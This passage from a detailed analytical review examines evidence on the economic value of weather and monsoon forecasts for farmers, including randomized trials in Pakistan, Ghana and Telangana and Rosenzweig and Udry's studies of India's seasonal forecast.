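| Odisha, India | Crop advice with weather advisories | Rice farmers across the state | Followed advisory calls | Not reported | $4.50–13 higher |
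| Bangladesh | Potato blight alerts | Potato farmers | 8% more fertilizer | 7% higher | Not reported |

### Where $5 to $141 comes from

In October 2025 the Innovation Commission summed up this research for governments and development banks. It reported that four randomized trials found gains of between $5 and $141 per farmer, in 2023 dollars. A fifth trial, on monsoon onset in Telangana, measured food consumption and welfare instead. The Commission used this range to argue that many forecast programmes would return more than $100 for every dollar spent.

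The four trials were in Colombia, Odisha, Pakistan and Benin. The Commission doesn't say which trials produced the top and bottom of the range. The bottom is probably from Odisha, where the average gain started at $4.50. The top may be the $103 labour saving in Colombia, which would be roughly $144 after adjusting for the rise in US prices of about 40% between 2010 and 2023. If so, the highest figure comes from an estimate that the Commission calls imprecise, in a trial where four-fifths of the messages were about prices. If the top comes from Benin instead, it depends on data from six villages.

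The claim that forecasts raised profit is hardest to justify for Pakistan, where Rudder and Viviano did not report a gain. Their most favourable estimate compares farmers who were and weren't sent the forecast, allowing for the share of farmers in each tehsil who received it. It is a gain of 1,700 rupees an acre, or about $6 to $8 at the exchange rates of 2022 and 2023, on an average profit of 25,000 rupees. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 8,000 rupees to a gain of about 11,400, so the estimated gain could easily be due to chance.

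The same calculation shows profit falling as more farmers in a tehsil receive the forecast. That estimate is just as uncertain, but it is the relevant one for a government planning to send a forecast to everybody, and the fall is large enough to outweigh the gain of 1,700 rupees. Spending on inputs went up, so the trial doesn't show a cost saving either. The October 2024 version of the paper supports the claim that farmers and their neighbours changed when they worked, but it doesn't justify counting Pakistan among the trials that found a monetary gain.

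The range also leaves out two trials that found no gain. Researchers in Ghana measured profit for more than 3,000 households and found no discernible effect, and Fafchamps and Minten found none in Maharashtra. The figures "$5 to $141" are the smallest and largest of four estimates, chosen from at least six trials, so they don't show the range of gains a farmer can expect. Including the two omitted results would lower the bottom of the range to about zero.

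These results do not show that sending forecasts is a bad use of money. Odisha's service cost $0.76 per farmer a year when it reached 1.4 million people and less than $0.20 when it reached 5 million, so a gain of one dollar per farmer would be more than five times the cost at the larger scale. But this comparison leaves out what farmers spend in response to the forecasts. In Pakistan, farmers in high-share tehsils spent about $30 an acre more on inputs, over a hundred times the cost of a year of calls at Odisha's lower price. Whether forecasts are profitable depends almost entirely on the return on that spending, and measuring it would take a far larger survey than any of these trials had.

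The Commission also discloses that its chair, the economist Michael Kremer, sits on the board of the non-profit that ran the Pakistan calls and published the Odisha trial. This is a good reason to check the original papers, though it doesn't show that the range is wrong.

### Why surveys find so much more

A West African service that sells rain forecasts by text message reported that its subscribers' yields rose 47% and their incomes 80%. No randomized trial has found gains nearly that large. The difference comes mostly from who answers the service's surveys and what they are asked to remember.

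Farmers who pay for a forecast are not typical. They have a phone, some cash and an interest in new methods, and they may well have had better harvests than their neighbours before they signed up. If subscribers harvest 1.5 tonnes a hectare and their neighbours 1 tonne, a survey will show a 50% advantage, even if the gap was the same the year before the service began. In Maharashtra, only one farmer in 250 subscribed, so the subscribers must have been an unusual group. If the service could nearly double a farmer's income for $1.50 a month, more would probably have signed up, although some may have heard the forecasts free from a neighbour.

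Some surveys ask subscribers to compare their harvests before and after joining. This removes the fixed differences between farmers, but the result also reflects changes in the weather. If the researchers in Pakistan had compared farmers' harvests before and after the forecasts began, they would have concluded that the forecasts cut cotton yields by more than half. In a good year, the same method would make any service look highly effective. Farmers may also sign up after a bad season, and the next season is usually better whatever they do.

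Few smallholders keep accounts, so the surveys also rely on memory, and farmers who have paid for a service and are talking to someone sent by the company may tend to remember the good years. The surveys also miss farmers who cancelled because they found the forecasts useless.

Ignitia offers the cleanest comparison because both methods have been applied to it in the same country. The survey of subscribers found an average gain of $476 a year, while the trial found no discernible effect on profit. The trial can't rule out a small gain, but it would very likely have detected an average gain of $476 among households that grew a few acres of maize and groundnuts and made profits near zero.

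India's official estimates have the same weakness. In 2020 the National Council of Applied Economic Research (NCAER), a research institute in Delhi, evaluated the government's spending on monsoon forecasting for the Ministry of Earth Sciences. It asked about 4,000 farmers which of nine practices, such as sowing date or irrigation timing, they had changed because of weather advisories. Households that had changed none earned an average of 198,000 rupees a year, and those that had changed all nine earned 302,000. NCAER treated such differences as the benefit of the forecasts and scaled them up to the country's rain-fed districts.

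A household needs irrigation to change its irrigation schedule, money to change its seed, and storage to change when it sells. Families that can change all nine practices are likely to be richer than families that can change none, with or without a forecast. The comparison group was also small, at around 80 households, because about 98% of the farmers said they had changed at least one practice. Any error in those households' incomes affects the estimate for the whole country.

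### What farmers do when a forecast is wrong

These trials tested the effect of access to a forecast, not the value of a more accurate one, but two studies give some idea of how accuracy affects whether farmers keep listening.

In Pakistan, the rain forecasts were right on 79% of days on average and on 61% of days in the worst tehsil. Farmers listened to 22% of the calls on average, and to about 2 or 3 percentage points more where the share of correct days was 10 points higher. Rudder and Viviano did not randomize accuracy, so something else about those tehsils may explain the pattern. Two other measures showed the opposite pattern, with farmers listening slightly more where the forecasts of rainfall amounts or of temperatures were less accurate. Farmers may care whether it rains but not how much.

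Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025), in *Weathering Climate Change*, studied a voice-call service in India that forecast rain up to 15 days ahead. They ran a trial of the service, along with experiments in which farmers had money at stake on their answers, to see how farmers revised their beliefs when forecasts proved right or wrong. Demand was high at first. After a wrong forecast, farmers trusted the service less and used it less often, according to Precision Development, the non-profit that ran the project in Karnataka. Farmers were more forgiving of later mistakes if their first few forecasts had been correct or if the researchers had reminded them about climate change.

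An unlucky start could therefore drive away a service's audience, even if its forecasts are good on average. A forecaster who is right 80% of the time has about a 50% chance of getting at least one of the first three forecasts wrong. For a new service in a region where forecasts are still weak, losing listeners could do more harm than any single mistake, because people who have stopped answering the phone won't notice when the forecasts improve.

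## 2013 to 2025: monsoon rainfall forecasts in India and the difference accuracy makes

India's weather service issues a seasonal rainfall forecast that any farmer can hear. It has been right more often in some places than in others, which lets researchers estimate the effect of accuracy, something the phone trials did not test. In *Forecasting Profitability*, Rosenzweig and Udry (2013) compared what farmers did in these places, and in later papers they estimated the effects on profits, migration and wages. Farmers changed their spending mainly where the forecast had been accurate, and the forecast seems to have raised their profits there. The size of the gain is much less certain, partly because the researchers had only a few years of forecasts.

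### One forecast for a whole region

At the end of each June, as farmers are planting, the India Meteorological Department (IMD) forecasts how much rain will fall from July to September, as a percentage of normal. It uses information such as Himalayan snow cover and the weather over the Indian Ocean, so farmers can learn things from the forecast that they can't learn from local signs.

Rosenzweig and Udry measured skill by the correlation between the forecast and the rain that fell in a village over several years. A correlation of 1 means that the forecast and the rain rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that the forecast is no guide to the village's rain. A forecast that is always too high by the same amount has a lower meteorologist's skill score, but its correlation is unaffected.

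By this measure the forecast had little skill. From 1999 to 2006, its correlation with rainfall in 212 villages across India was only 0.13. For the country as a whole, it correctly predicted whether rain would be above or below normal only slightly more than half the time. But the average correlation was above zero in 39 of 97 districts, and it was highest in the north-east. ICRISAT, an international crop research institute, surveyed six other villages. For 2005 to 2011, the correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.45 in the four Maharashtra villages and were −0.16 and −0.40 in the two Andhra Pradesh villages.

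The figures are low partly because IMD issued a single forecast for each of three or four huge regions. The correlation between two villages' monthly rainfall falls below 0.5 once they are more than about 100 kilometres apart, so even a perfect forecast of a region's total rainfall would often be wrong for a particular village.

### What farmers spent at planting

Money spent preparing land and planting pays off only if enough rain falls. Rosenzweig and Udry estimated that an extra 10,000 rupees of this spending would add about 20,000 rupees to profit in a year of average rain and 40,000 in a fairly wet year, but less than 10,000 in the driest year. Farmers who trust the forecast therefore have good reason to spend more when it predicts good rain and less when it doesn't.

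Rosenzweig and Udry (2019), in *Assessing the Benefits of Long-Run Weather Forecasting for the Rural Poor*, tested this in 20 villages in six states from 2009 to 2014. ICRISAT had recorded what farmers spent and when, so the researchers could identify spending after the forecast but before most of the rain. They compared the same farmer across different years.

When the forecast was for less than 98% of normal rainfall, farmers spent 15.8% less at planting. They cut spending by just over 18% in villages where the researchers judged the forecast to have skill, and by 4.4% in Andhra Pradesh, where they judged it to have none. This difference is significant only at the 10% level. It is somewhat clearer when the researchers use the forecast percentage itself instead of dividing forecasts into good and bad. In that analysis, each extra percentage point of forecast rain raised spending by 3.2%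 in the villages where they judged the forecast to have skill and by 0.65% in Andhra Pradesh.

A national survey from 1999 and 2007–08 gives similar but less clear results. Farmers responded more favourably to a good forecast in districts with a higher correlation. In the 2013 paper, this difference was much smaller for farmers with irrigated land, as one would expect, because they depend less on rain. The 2019 paper reports that in an average district with skill, a forecast one point higher raised spending by 5.2%. This leaves out an estimated 6% fall that applies to all districts. The fall is not statistically significant, but including it brings the total effect to about zero.

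### Profit when the forecast is right and when it is wrong

Rosenzweig and Udry then looked at farm profit in the villages where the forecasts had skill, counting the family's own labour as a cost. After a forecast of good rain, each extra millimetre of rain over the season raised a farmer's profit by 37 rupees. After a forecast of poor rain, it raised profit by only 29 rupees, because farmers had invested less and chosen safer methods. Farmers also stood to lose more after a forecast of good rain if the rain didn't come.

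From this gap of eight rupees per millimetre, Rosenzweig and Udry calculated the value of a correct forecast. They compared a good season with a bad one in which rainfall was one standard deviation (SD) lower. A correct forecast raised profit by 11.5%, and an incorrect one lowered it by the same amount. If the forecast is right with probability p, the average gain is

p × 11.5% − (1 − p) × 11.5% = (2p − 1) × 11.5%.

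| How often the forecast is right | Contribution of correct forecasts | Contribution of wrong forecasts | Average change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +5.75% | −5.75% | 0 |
| 60% | +6.9% | −4.6% | +2.3% |
| 75% | +8.6% | −2.9% | +5.75% |

A forecast that is right half the time is worth nothing. Raising accuracy from 60% to 75% makes a forecast two and a half times as valuable, even if farmers use it exactly as before. They would probably respond more strongly, since they would trust it more. If they responded twice as strongly to the 75% forecast, so that they gained or lost 23% instead of 11.5%, their average gain would be 11.5%, five times the gain at 60%.

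The simulations in the 2013 paper suggest that most of the value of accuracy comes from this stronger response. Raising the correlation by 0.1 added only about 250 rupees to a farmer's annual profit if she responded to the forecast as before, but 43,000 if she responded more as it improved. The second figure is hard to believe because it exceeds the average farmer's entire profit of about 33,000 rupees and depends on farmers continuing to raise their spending as far as the estimates imply.

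Using a forecast also makes income less steady. In one simulated run of 20 seasons, a farmer who followed the forecast earned 46,625 rupees a year on average, against 42,300 for one who spent the same amount every year, but her profits varied much more. Her worst result came when good rains were forecast and then failed, because she had spent more on a crop that did badly. Ordinary rainfall insurance pays the same for a drought whatever the forecast was, so it would not fully cover this loss. Rosenzweig and Udry suggested insurance that pays out when bad weather follows a forecast of good weather.

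### Landless workers

Many rural households own no land and work for wages, and some leave for the city during the growing season. A forecast of poor rain gives them a reason to leave early, before the local harvest fails. In the 2019 study, a bad forecast raised the share of men away from their village in July and August by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 6.4%.

A bad forecast could raise or lower planting wages, because farmers want fewer workers but some workers leave. In the ICRISAT villages, planting wages were 5.7% higher after a bad forecast, so the loss of workers seems to have mattered more. In a national labour survey, planting wages were about 2% lower after a bad forecast in districts where the forecasts had skill.

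A wrong forecast can hurt workers too. *Rainfall Forecasts, Weather and Wages over the Agricultural Production Cycle* (Rosenzweig and Udry, 2014) uses wage data from around 100 Indian districts between 2005 and 2010. A forecast of good rain leads some men to stay instead of migrating for work. If the rains then fail, more workers compete for less work at harvest, and wages fall further than they would have without a forecast. Rainfall insurance for farmers doesn't protect workers from this loss. India's rural employment guarantee, which offers public work at a minimum wage, reduced the fall in harvest wages in bad years.

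Workers gain much less than farmers from a correct forecast. Rosenzweig and Udry estimate the gain at 25 rupees (about 50 cents) for each worker who changes plans because of the forecast. Only 2.35% of landless workers do so, which gives a total of 61 million rupees for India's 105 million casual labourers. This estimate leaves out the effect of forecasts on wages, so it misses any loss to workers who stay in the village and are paid less.

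### From 20 villages to 29 billion rupees

Rosenzweig and Udry estimated the national gain to farmers at 29.1 billion rupees, or roughly $600 million, by multiplying 11.5% of the average profit in the ICRISAT villages by India's 118.7 million farmers. They called this a lower bound because farmers would respond more strongly if forecasts became more accurate.

The total works out at 245 rupees per farmer, but the eight-rupee gap implies about ten times as much. The standard deviation of seasonal rainfall in the original six villages was about 320 millimetres, and at eight rupees per millimetre, that comes to more than 2,500 rupees. The paper doesn't give the average profit used in the calculation, so it is hard to tell which figure is wrong.

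More importantly, 29.1 billion rupees is the gain when a forecast is correct, and the average gain is smaller because forecasts are sometimes wrong. If forecasts were right 60% of the time, the same method would put the average gain at a fifth of that, or 5.8 billion rupees. At the national accuracy of slightly over 50%, the gain would be almost nothing. Even 5.8 billion rupees a year, about $125 million, would be well above the cost of the Monsoon Mission, a research programme to improve India's forecasts that began in 2012 with $48 million for five years. But nobody knew whether the programme would raise accuracy to 60% across the country.

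The ICRISAT villages are also not typical of India. In the 2013 paper, rainfall in the original six villages varied more than twice as much from year to year as in the national survey, and farmers there had less irrigation. Both differences make a forecast more valuable than it would be on a typical Indian farm. The model also assumes that each village is too small to affect crop prices. That is reasonable for 20 villages, but if farmers all over India planted more after the same forecast, prices could fall, as in Lave's and Babcock's calculations.

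### Is accuracy really the cause?

Farmers in districts where the forecasts have skill might respond more to them for other reasons, because these districts are also wetter, grow more rice and have better access to banks. When Rosenzweig and Udry controlled for these differences, the estimated effect of forecast skill on farmers' response hardly changed. When they also controlled for soil type, the estimate was slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant.

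The comparison group in the village study was a single state, Andhra Pradesh, so anything else unusual about that state could look like an effect of inaccurate forecasts. For example, in the 2013 paper, farmers there seemed to invest more after a profitable year, which suggests that they were short of cash and might have been unable to respond even to a forecast they believed.

Farmers may also have been responding to the first rains and not to the forecast. The two tend to agree where a forecast is accurate, so this could produce the pattern the researchers found. To check, they added actual July-to-September rainfall to the 2013 analysis of the six villages. The forecast still predicted spending, and actual rainfall didn't help to predict it. This is reassuring, but they couldn't make the same check in the national survey, which had no rainfall data for its final year.

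Luck probably accounts for some of the measured skill. With seven years of data, a correlation must be above about 0.75 to be confidently distinguished from zero, and none of the six villages comes close. A useless forecast would correlate positively with rain in about half of all districts by chance, and the actual figure was 39 of 97. Those 39 districts lie next to each other, but this isn't much evidence of skill, because neighbouring districts share the same rain and would share the same luck. The 2019 paper also matches the Maharashtra villages to a different regional forecast from the 2013 paper but reports identical correlations, so the researchers may have carried over the old figures.

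Farmers' response to forecast accuracy could be real even if the measured accuracy is partly luck. Farmers see the same track record as the researchers, and might well trust a forecast that had been right for several years by chance. But they would gain nothing from such a forecast in the future.

The small number of forecasts is a more serious limit. The village study covers thousands of farm seasons but only 12 forecasts, from two regions over six years. In the region that includes Maharashtra, the "good" forecasts were 98% or 99% of normal and the "bad" ones 94% to 96%. Farmers seem unlikely to have cut their spending by nearly a fifth over so small a difference, unless news reports made it sound larger. Crop prices or credit may also have differed between those years. The estimates also differ widely between papers. In the 2013 paper, a forecast one point higher raised planting investment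 by 48%, compared with 2.5% in the 2019 paper, which covered more villages and mostly later years.

Profits are even more sensitive to the years studied. Rosenzweig and Udry (2019), in *External Validity in a Stochastic World*, showed that returns to farm investment in India vary significantly over time, so an estimate from a few seasons is less precise than its margin of error implies. The researchers also estimated the gain in profit only in villages where the forecasts had skill. Repeating the calculation in Andhra Pradesh, where there should be no gain, would have been a useful test. It is fairly safe to conclude that farmers pay more attention to forecasts that have been right. The estimate that doing so raises their profits by 11.5% is rough, because it is based on few forecasts.

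### How coffee growers learned whether to trust a forecast

Indian farmers have had more than a century to judge IMD's monsoon forecast. Surendra and colleagues found that farmers trusted a new service less after a wrong forecast, and measured how much less they used it. From 2024, more than 27,000 coffee growers in Karnataka received a recorded call every five days with a rain forecast for the next five days.

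The researchers describe trust as a number between 0 and 1 that a farmer updates after each forecast:

new trust = (1 − g) × old trust + g × a

Here a is 1 if the forecast was right and 0 if it was wrong, and g is the weight she gives to the latest result. The weight shrinks as she gains experience, and in the researchers' illustration it is 0.2 for the first forecast, 0.1 for the second and 0.02 for the tenth. If a farmer starts with a trust of 0.5 and the first forecast is wrong, her trust drops to 0.4 and her chance of answering the next call falls from 50% to 27%. If her trust is 0.6 when the tenth forecast is wrong, it drops only to 0.588, and her chance of answering falls from 73% to 71%.

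The growers behaved roughly like this, though the effects were smaller. They answered about 61% of calls after a correct forecast. After a false alarm, when the service had forecast rain and none fell, the same grower was 4.5 percentage points less likely to answer the next call. The researchers' headline 15% drop comes from comparing different growers, which is less reliable. False alarms reduced answering more among growers without working irrigation and those growing arabica, the more weather-sensitive kind of coffee, presumably because they lose more from a mistake. The effect was smaller among growers in areas with very variable rainfall.

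A later false alarm discouraged growers about a third less when the first five forecasts had all been right. Chance determined which growers received five correct forecasts at the start, so the comparison is close to a natural experiment. But everyone within an area of about 18 by 18 kilometres received the same forecast, and there were only 21 such areas, so the estimate is less certain than the number of growers suggests.

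An error is weak evidence that the forecasts are poor, so some loss of trust after one is reasonable. Before the service began, the researchers tested whether growers would lose trust even when they had no reason to. In a game, 1,212 growers saw the chance of rain in two villages and chose where a trader should sell umbrellas or hot tea. A random draw then decided the weather according to the stated chances, so a dry day after a "60% chance of rain" was no sign of a bad forecast. Growers picked the better village about 87% of the time. After a forecast had failed, they did so about three percentage points less often and staked less on their choice.

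A service could try to prevent this by explaining what a probability means. Growers in randomly chosen villages received six extra calls saying that an 80% chance of rain means rain eight times out of ten. Wrong forecasts put these growers off less, but the share of forecast calls they answered was about three percentage points lower overall, probably because they were tired of the calls. More accurate forecasts may be better at keeping growers listening, as they seemed to be among the cotton growers in Pakistan.

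The study measured trust and use, not harvests or profits. The best evidence that growers valued the forecasts is that, before the service began, they offered to pay an average of 25.55 rupees (about 30 cents) a month in an exercise designed to reveal how much they were truly willing to pay. Providing the service to 50,000 growers would cost about 8 rupees each. Growers who later answered more than half of the calls had offered only 6% more than the rest.

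## 2022 to 2025: the monsoon-onset trial in Telangana

Rosenzweig and Udry could study only forecasts that India's weather service had already issued, most of which predicted local rain poorly. In 2022 five economists gave farmers in the southern state of Telangana a forecast with a much better record there. It predicted the monsoon's arrival date about 40 days ahead, and the economists chose at random which villages would get it. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) report that the forecast led farmers who had expected an early monsoon to plant less land and those who had expected a late one to plant more. Families also spent a little more on food, but the researchers found no gain in farm profit.

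### What a late monsoon costs

When the rains come late, crops have less time to grow and may flower or ripen in worse weather. Burlig and colleagues compared harvests in each Indian district from 1997 to 2022 with the date the rains began, holding total rainfall constant. A monsoon that arrived three weeks late cut rice yields by 2–3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2–8.6%.

The estimate for Africa is similar. Kim Taveras (2025) found in *Shifting Seasons* that a one-week delay in the rains cut yields by about 2% and consumption per person by about 1% across six countries. Farmers there planted just over half a day later for each week of delay, although surveys that record only the month of planting may understate this. Some sow too soon because of false onsets, in which a dry spell follows early rain. In years when the rains came late, a false onset more than doubled the loss.

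The farms in the Telangana trial produced crops worth about $2,420 on average, so a three-week delay would cost such a farm roughly $50 to $210, depending on the crop. A forecast can help a farmer reduce this loss, for example by planting less land or choosing another crop. The loss may be higher than these figures, because yields don't reflect the fields that farmers leave empty in years when the monsoon is late.

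### A forecast for Telangana

India's official onset forecast covers Kerala, at the country's south-western tip, and comes out about two weeks before the rains arrive there. The monsoon doesn't advance steadily northwards, so the Kerala date barely helps predict onset elsewhere. Fewer than 10% of the farmers in the trial had heard about the coming season from a government source, and most relied on other farmers.

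The new forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. It uses temperature and humidity in the months before the monsoon to estimate when the rains will set in over a particular region. The institute's scientists tested the method on the years from 1965 to 2015 and counted a forecast as correct if the rains began within seven days of the predicted date. It was correct in about 73% of those years and in all of the most recent ten.

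The date of monsoon onset in Telangana has a standard deviation of about 20 days. If the dates follow a bell curve, predicting the average date every year would be accurate to within a week only about 27% of the time, so the forecast's 73% is a large improvement. But the 20-day figure comes from different weather data from the back-test. If the true figure were 10 days, the average date would be within a week about half the time, and the forecast's advantage would be smaller. The forecast's perfect recent record may also be partly luck, since a forecast that is right 73% of the time has only a 4% chance of being right ten times in a row.

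The 2022 forecast was that the monsoon would probably start between 11 and 19 June, with a dry spell until 29 June and continuous rain after that. The weather roughly matched it. All 25 of the researchers' rain gauges recorded some rain in the forecast onset window, and the rain then slackened for about two weeks before picking up again.

Burlig and colleagues describe this as an average monsoon and a correct forecast, but that depends on dating the monsoon from the first rain. For the insurance they sold in other villages, they used a stricter rule that required at least 30 millimetres of rain in five days and no long dry spell afterwards. By that rule, the monsoon was at least 15 days late at 13 of the 25 gauges. They deliberately made the rule generous to farmers, but it is closer to what a farmer needs to know before sowing than the first rain is. The warning about the dry spell may have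 been as useful to farmers as the date of the first rain.

### Why the same forecast should push farmers in opposite directions

A forecast changes a farmer's plans only if it differs from what she already expected. In the researchers' model, she combines the two, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain:

new expected date = w × forecast date + (1 − w) × old expected date

Here w = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σ_f²), where σₚ is the standard deviation of her own expectation and σ_f is that of the forecast's errors. If σₚ is 12 days and σ_f is 6 days, then w = 144 / 180 = 0.8, and she moves 80% of the way from her own estimate to the forecast.

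Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monsoon is forecast to arrive on 15 June and a farmer plants 2 hectares if she expects the rains on that date. She plants 0.03 hectares less for each day later she expects them, because she has less to gain from a short season.

| | Expected date, no forecast | Expected date, forecast | Land planted, no forecast | Land planted, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
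| Expects an early monsoon | 1 June | 12 June | 2.4 ha | 2.1 ha |
| Expects an average monsoon | 15 June | 15 June | 2.0 ha | 2.0 ha |
| Expects a late monsoon | 29 June | 18 June | 1.6 ha | 1.9 ha |
| Average | 15 June | 15 June | 2.0 ha | 2.0 ha |

Two of the three farmers change their plans, but the average plan stays the same. The 2022 forecast was a good test of this idea because it was close to what the average farmer expected. If it had been for a very late monsoon, nearly all farmers would have had reason to cut back.

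### Two hundred and fifty villages

The researchers chose 250 villages in two districts, excluding heavily irrigated ones and keeping the villages far enough apart to limit the spread of news between them. They randomly assigned 100 villages to the forecast, 50 to an offer of insurance against a late monsoon, and 100 to neither. About five households took part in each village, 1,240 in all, and very few dropped out.

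In May 2022 survey staff visited every household. The researchers worked with ICRISAT, the crop research institute whose village surveys Rosenzweig and Udry had used, because farmers knew and trusted it. Farmers bid for the forecast in an exercise designed to reveal what they would pay. The researchers had set 95% of the prices at zero without telling the farmers, and about 88% of households in the forecast villages took the forecast. The average bid was $1.08, though a farmer who expects to hear the forecast from a neighbour has little reason to bid more.

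Staff gave each farmer ten beans to spread over the *kartes*, periods of about two weeks in the local farming calendar, to show when they expected the monsoon to arrive. Three beans on one *karte* meant a 30% chance that it would arrive then. The average farmer was close to the right date, but some expected the rains up to four weeks earlier than others. Almost half of the variation was between farmers in the same village.

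In the comparison villages, 59% of the farmers who expected an early monsoon grew a cash crop such as cotton, compared with about 42% of those who expected a late one. The farmers who expected an early monsoon also spent about $300 more on the season. Other differences between the groups, such as how much land they had, may explain part of this.

Staff returned in early June and repeated the bean exercise. Expectations in the forecast villages were now 26% closer to the forecast date than in the comparison villages, a difference of about two and a half days. Expectations in the insurance villages had not moved closer, which makes sense because the insurance included no weather information.

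It is not entirely clear how the forecast changed farmers' beliefs. Between May and June, farmers in the comparison villages pushed back the date they expected the monsoon by about ten days, probably because early June had arrived without the rain some of them expected. The forecast seems mainly to have kept the farmers who received it from pushing their dates back as far, so on average they expected an earlier monsoon than farmers without it. Burlig and colleagues report the change in beliefs for all farmers together, not separately for those who had first expected an early or late monsoon. We can therefore only infer from what the optimists planted that the forecast persuaded them to expect later rain.

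### What farmers did with it

The researchers divided farmers into three groups by when, as of May, they expected the monsoon to arrive, and compared each group with farmers in the comparison villages who had expected similar dates. Their published plan had only two groups, early and late, but they added a middle group because about 40% of farmers had expected the monsoon within the forecast window. They disclosed the change, and the pattern is similar when they use the expected date itself instead of groups.

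| Effect of the forecast on farmers who had expected | An early monsoon | An average monsoon | A late monsoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land planted | −22%† | −3% | +21% |
| Share growing a cash crop | +2 points | +5 points | +17 points† |
| Spending on inputs | −9% | −4% | +31%† |
| Harvest | −25%† | −16% | +22% |
| Farm profit | −$401 | −$119 | −$65 |
| Share with a non-farm business | +6 points | +1 point | −5 points |
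| Profit from non-farm business | +$80 | +$17 | −$44 |

† Statistically significant at the 5% level. Percentages are of the average in the comparison villages.

The optimists cut back, the pessimists expanded, and the farmers who heard what they already expected changed little. An index of investment that combines land, cash crops and spending rose by 0.31 standard deviations among the pessimists and fell by 0.08 among the optimists, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Few families had a business outside farming, but the changes in those businesses went in the opposite direction, which may mean that farmers were moving money and time between farming and business.

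The overall pattern is more convincing than any single number in the table. The group that had expected a late monsoon was the smallest, with 93 households in the forecast villages and 119 in the comparison villages. Its 21% gain in land was significant only at the 10% level. When the researchers regrouped households by whether their expected date fell before, within or after the forecast *karte*, the late group's gain shrank to 15% and was no longer significant even at that level.

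Among the optimists, the forecast households happened to have about 0.6 hectares less land than the comparison households before the trial began. That gap is larger than the estimated 0.48-hectare drop in planting caused by the forecast. A few very large farms probably account for much of the gap, and the researchers adjusted for farmers' starting characteristics, which should remove some or all of its effect. The 22% figure is still less certain than the statistical test alone would indicate.

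### Profit and the July floods

The trial's most awkward result is that profit fell by $401 among farmers who had expected an early monsoon. That is about 40% of the $971 average profit in the comparison villages, though the fall is significant only at the 10% level. These farmers harvested crops worth $535 less and saved only $130 on inputs, which suggests that the land they left empty would have been worth planting.

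The researchers calculated profit by subtracting only what farmers spent, not the value of unpaid family work, so part of the fall may be the return on work the family no longer did. But the families don't seem to have made up the money elsewhere. Their business profits rose by $80, which could be chance, and their wages from other people's farms and other jobs fell by $114.

Heavy rain flooded parts of Telangana in early July, and 54% of the farmers reported losing crops to floods or storms. Floods could explain why the pessimists, who had planted more and so had more to lose, earned nothing from their extra planting. They spent $442 more on inputs but harvested crops worth only $390 more. Floods are a poor explanation for the optimists' results, because they had planted less and so had less to lose.

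Burlig and colleagues repeated the analysis for the 554 farmers who reported no flood losses. In this group, pessimists harvested 57% more than similar farmers without the forecast, and their profit was about $500 higher. Optimists' profit was still $341 lower. An earlier abstract of the study, *Long-range forecasts as climate adaptation*, listed higher profit for flood-free pessimists among the main findings. In the latest version, the confidence interval for that profit difference runs from a loss of about $500 to a gain of about $1,500.

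The flood analysis is weak evidence. The researchers thought of it after seeing the results, and it leaves only about 100 farmers who had expected a late monsoon. It also relies on farmers' own reports of damage, which may reflect what they planted as well as how much it rained. Farmers in the insurance villages were 17 percentage points more likely to report storm damage than those in the comparison villages, a large gap given that the researchers assigned villages at random. Reports of damage were similar in the forecast and comparison villages, which is reassuring. The analysis makes it plausible that the forecast would have raised the pessimists' harvests in a normal year, but it doesn't show that the forecast would have raised their profit.

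### Food, debt and welfare

A farmer who plants less may put her money and time to better use elsewhere. Burlig and colleagues therefore treat household welfare as the main test, and some economists argue that farm profit is the wrong measure. In November, families in the forecast villages had spent $0.87 (7%) more per person on food over the previous 30 days. An index of food, other consumption, assets, livestock and savings was 0.06 standard deviations higher. Both results are only just significant at the 5% level.

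The food result is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes the researchers tested, and they added the index after writing their plan. Families also don't seem to have consumed more overall. They spent more on grain and milk and less on tobacco and alcohol, and their total spending per person was about $1 lower, out of $32, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

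The gains also appeared in unexpected groups. Food spending rose most clearly among farmers in the middle group, by $1.19 per person, although they had learned nothing new and had barely changed their planting. Perhaps having their expectations confirmed let them keep less money in reserve. The index rose most among the optimists, by 0.14 SD, although their farm profit had fallen. They had about $450 less debt than similar farmers without the forecast. Planting less land could explain some of that difference, but it is more than three times what they saved on inputs, so most of it must have another cause or be due to chance.

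The researchers compare the 0.06 SD gain with 0.02 SD from emergency loans and 0.11 SD from an irrigation scheme, both of which cost far more than a forecast. The comparison is loose because, as they acknowledged in an earlier version, *The value of forecasts* (2025), each study built its index from different components.

The trial's average effect on farm profit across all three groups was a loss of $213. That loss could easily be due to chance, but it is also missing from the Innovation Commission's range of $5 to $141.

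### Forecast or insurance

The insurance paid up to about $190 after the harvest if the monsoon was at least 15 days late. Farmers who thought such a delay likely were somewhat keener to buy it, but money after the harvest doesn't make a short season any better for crops. A farmer who expects a good season but fears being wrong has more reason to plant extra land once she is insured.

| Effect on farmers who had expected | An early monsoon | An average monsoon | A late monsoon |
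|---|---|---|---|
| Land planted, with forecast | −22% | −3% | +21% |
| Land planted, with insurance | +30% | +5% | −12% |
| Spending on inputs, with forecast | −9% | −4% | +31% |
| Spending on inputs, with insurance | +33% | +22% | −6% |

Insurance and the forecast had nearly opposite effects. Insured optimists planted more land, even though the season would turn out worse than they expected. The forecast would have led them to plant less. Pessimists, who had the most to gain from planting more, did not respond to insurance.

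Insured farmers were also 18 percentage points more likely to take out a farm loan. Their welfare didn't improve, possibly in part because of the storm damage they reported. The forecast villages had similar or better results without any insurance payouts. No village received both, so the trial can't show whether a forecast would help farmers use insurance better. An insurer would have to stop selling before the forecast came out, or farmers would buy mainly in years when it predicted a late monsoon.

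### One forecast in one season

Every farmer in the forecast villages received the same forecast in the same year, and it was correct. Based on its past record, the forecast will be wrong in about one year in four. If the monsoon had come late, a pessimistic farmer who had planted a fifth more land because of the forecast would have been worse off than without it. The trial therefore measures the value of a correct forecast, as does Rosenzweig and Udry's figure of 11.5%, and the average value over many years would be lower.

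Forecasts may also help least in an average year. Most farmers already expected the monsoon at close to the right time, so the forecast corrected only the minority who were far off. If the monsoon had come three weeks late, almost all farmers would have expected it too early, and their response to the forecast would have been larger and mostly in one direction. Nobody has yet run a comparable trial in a year when the monsoon was that late.

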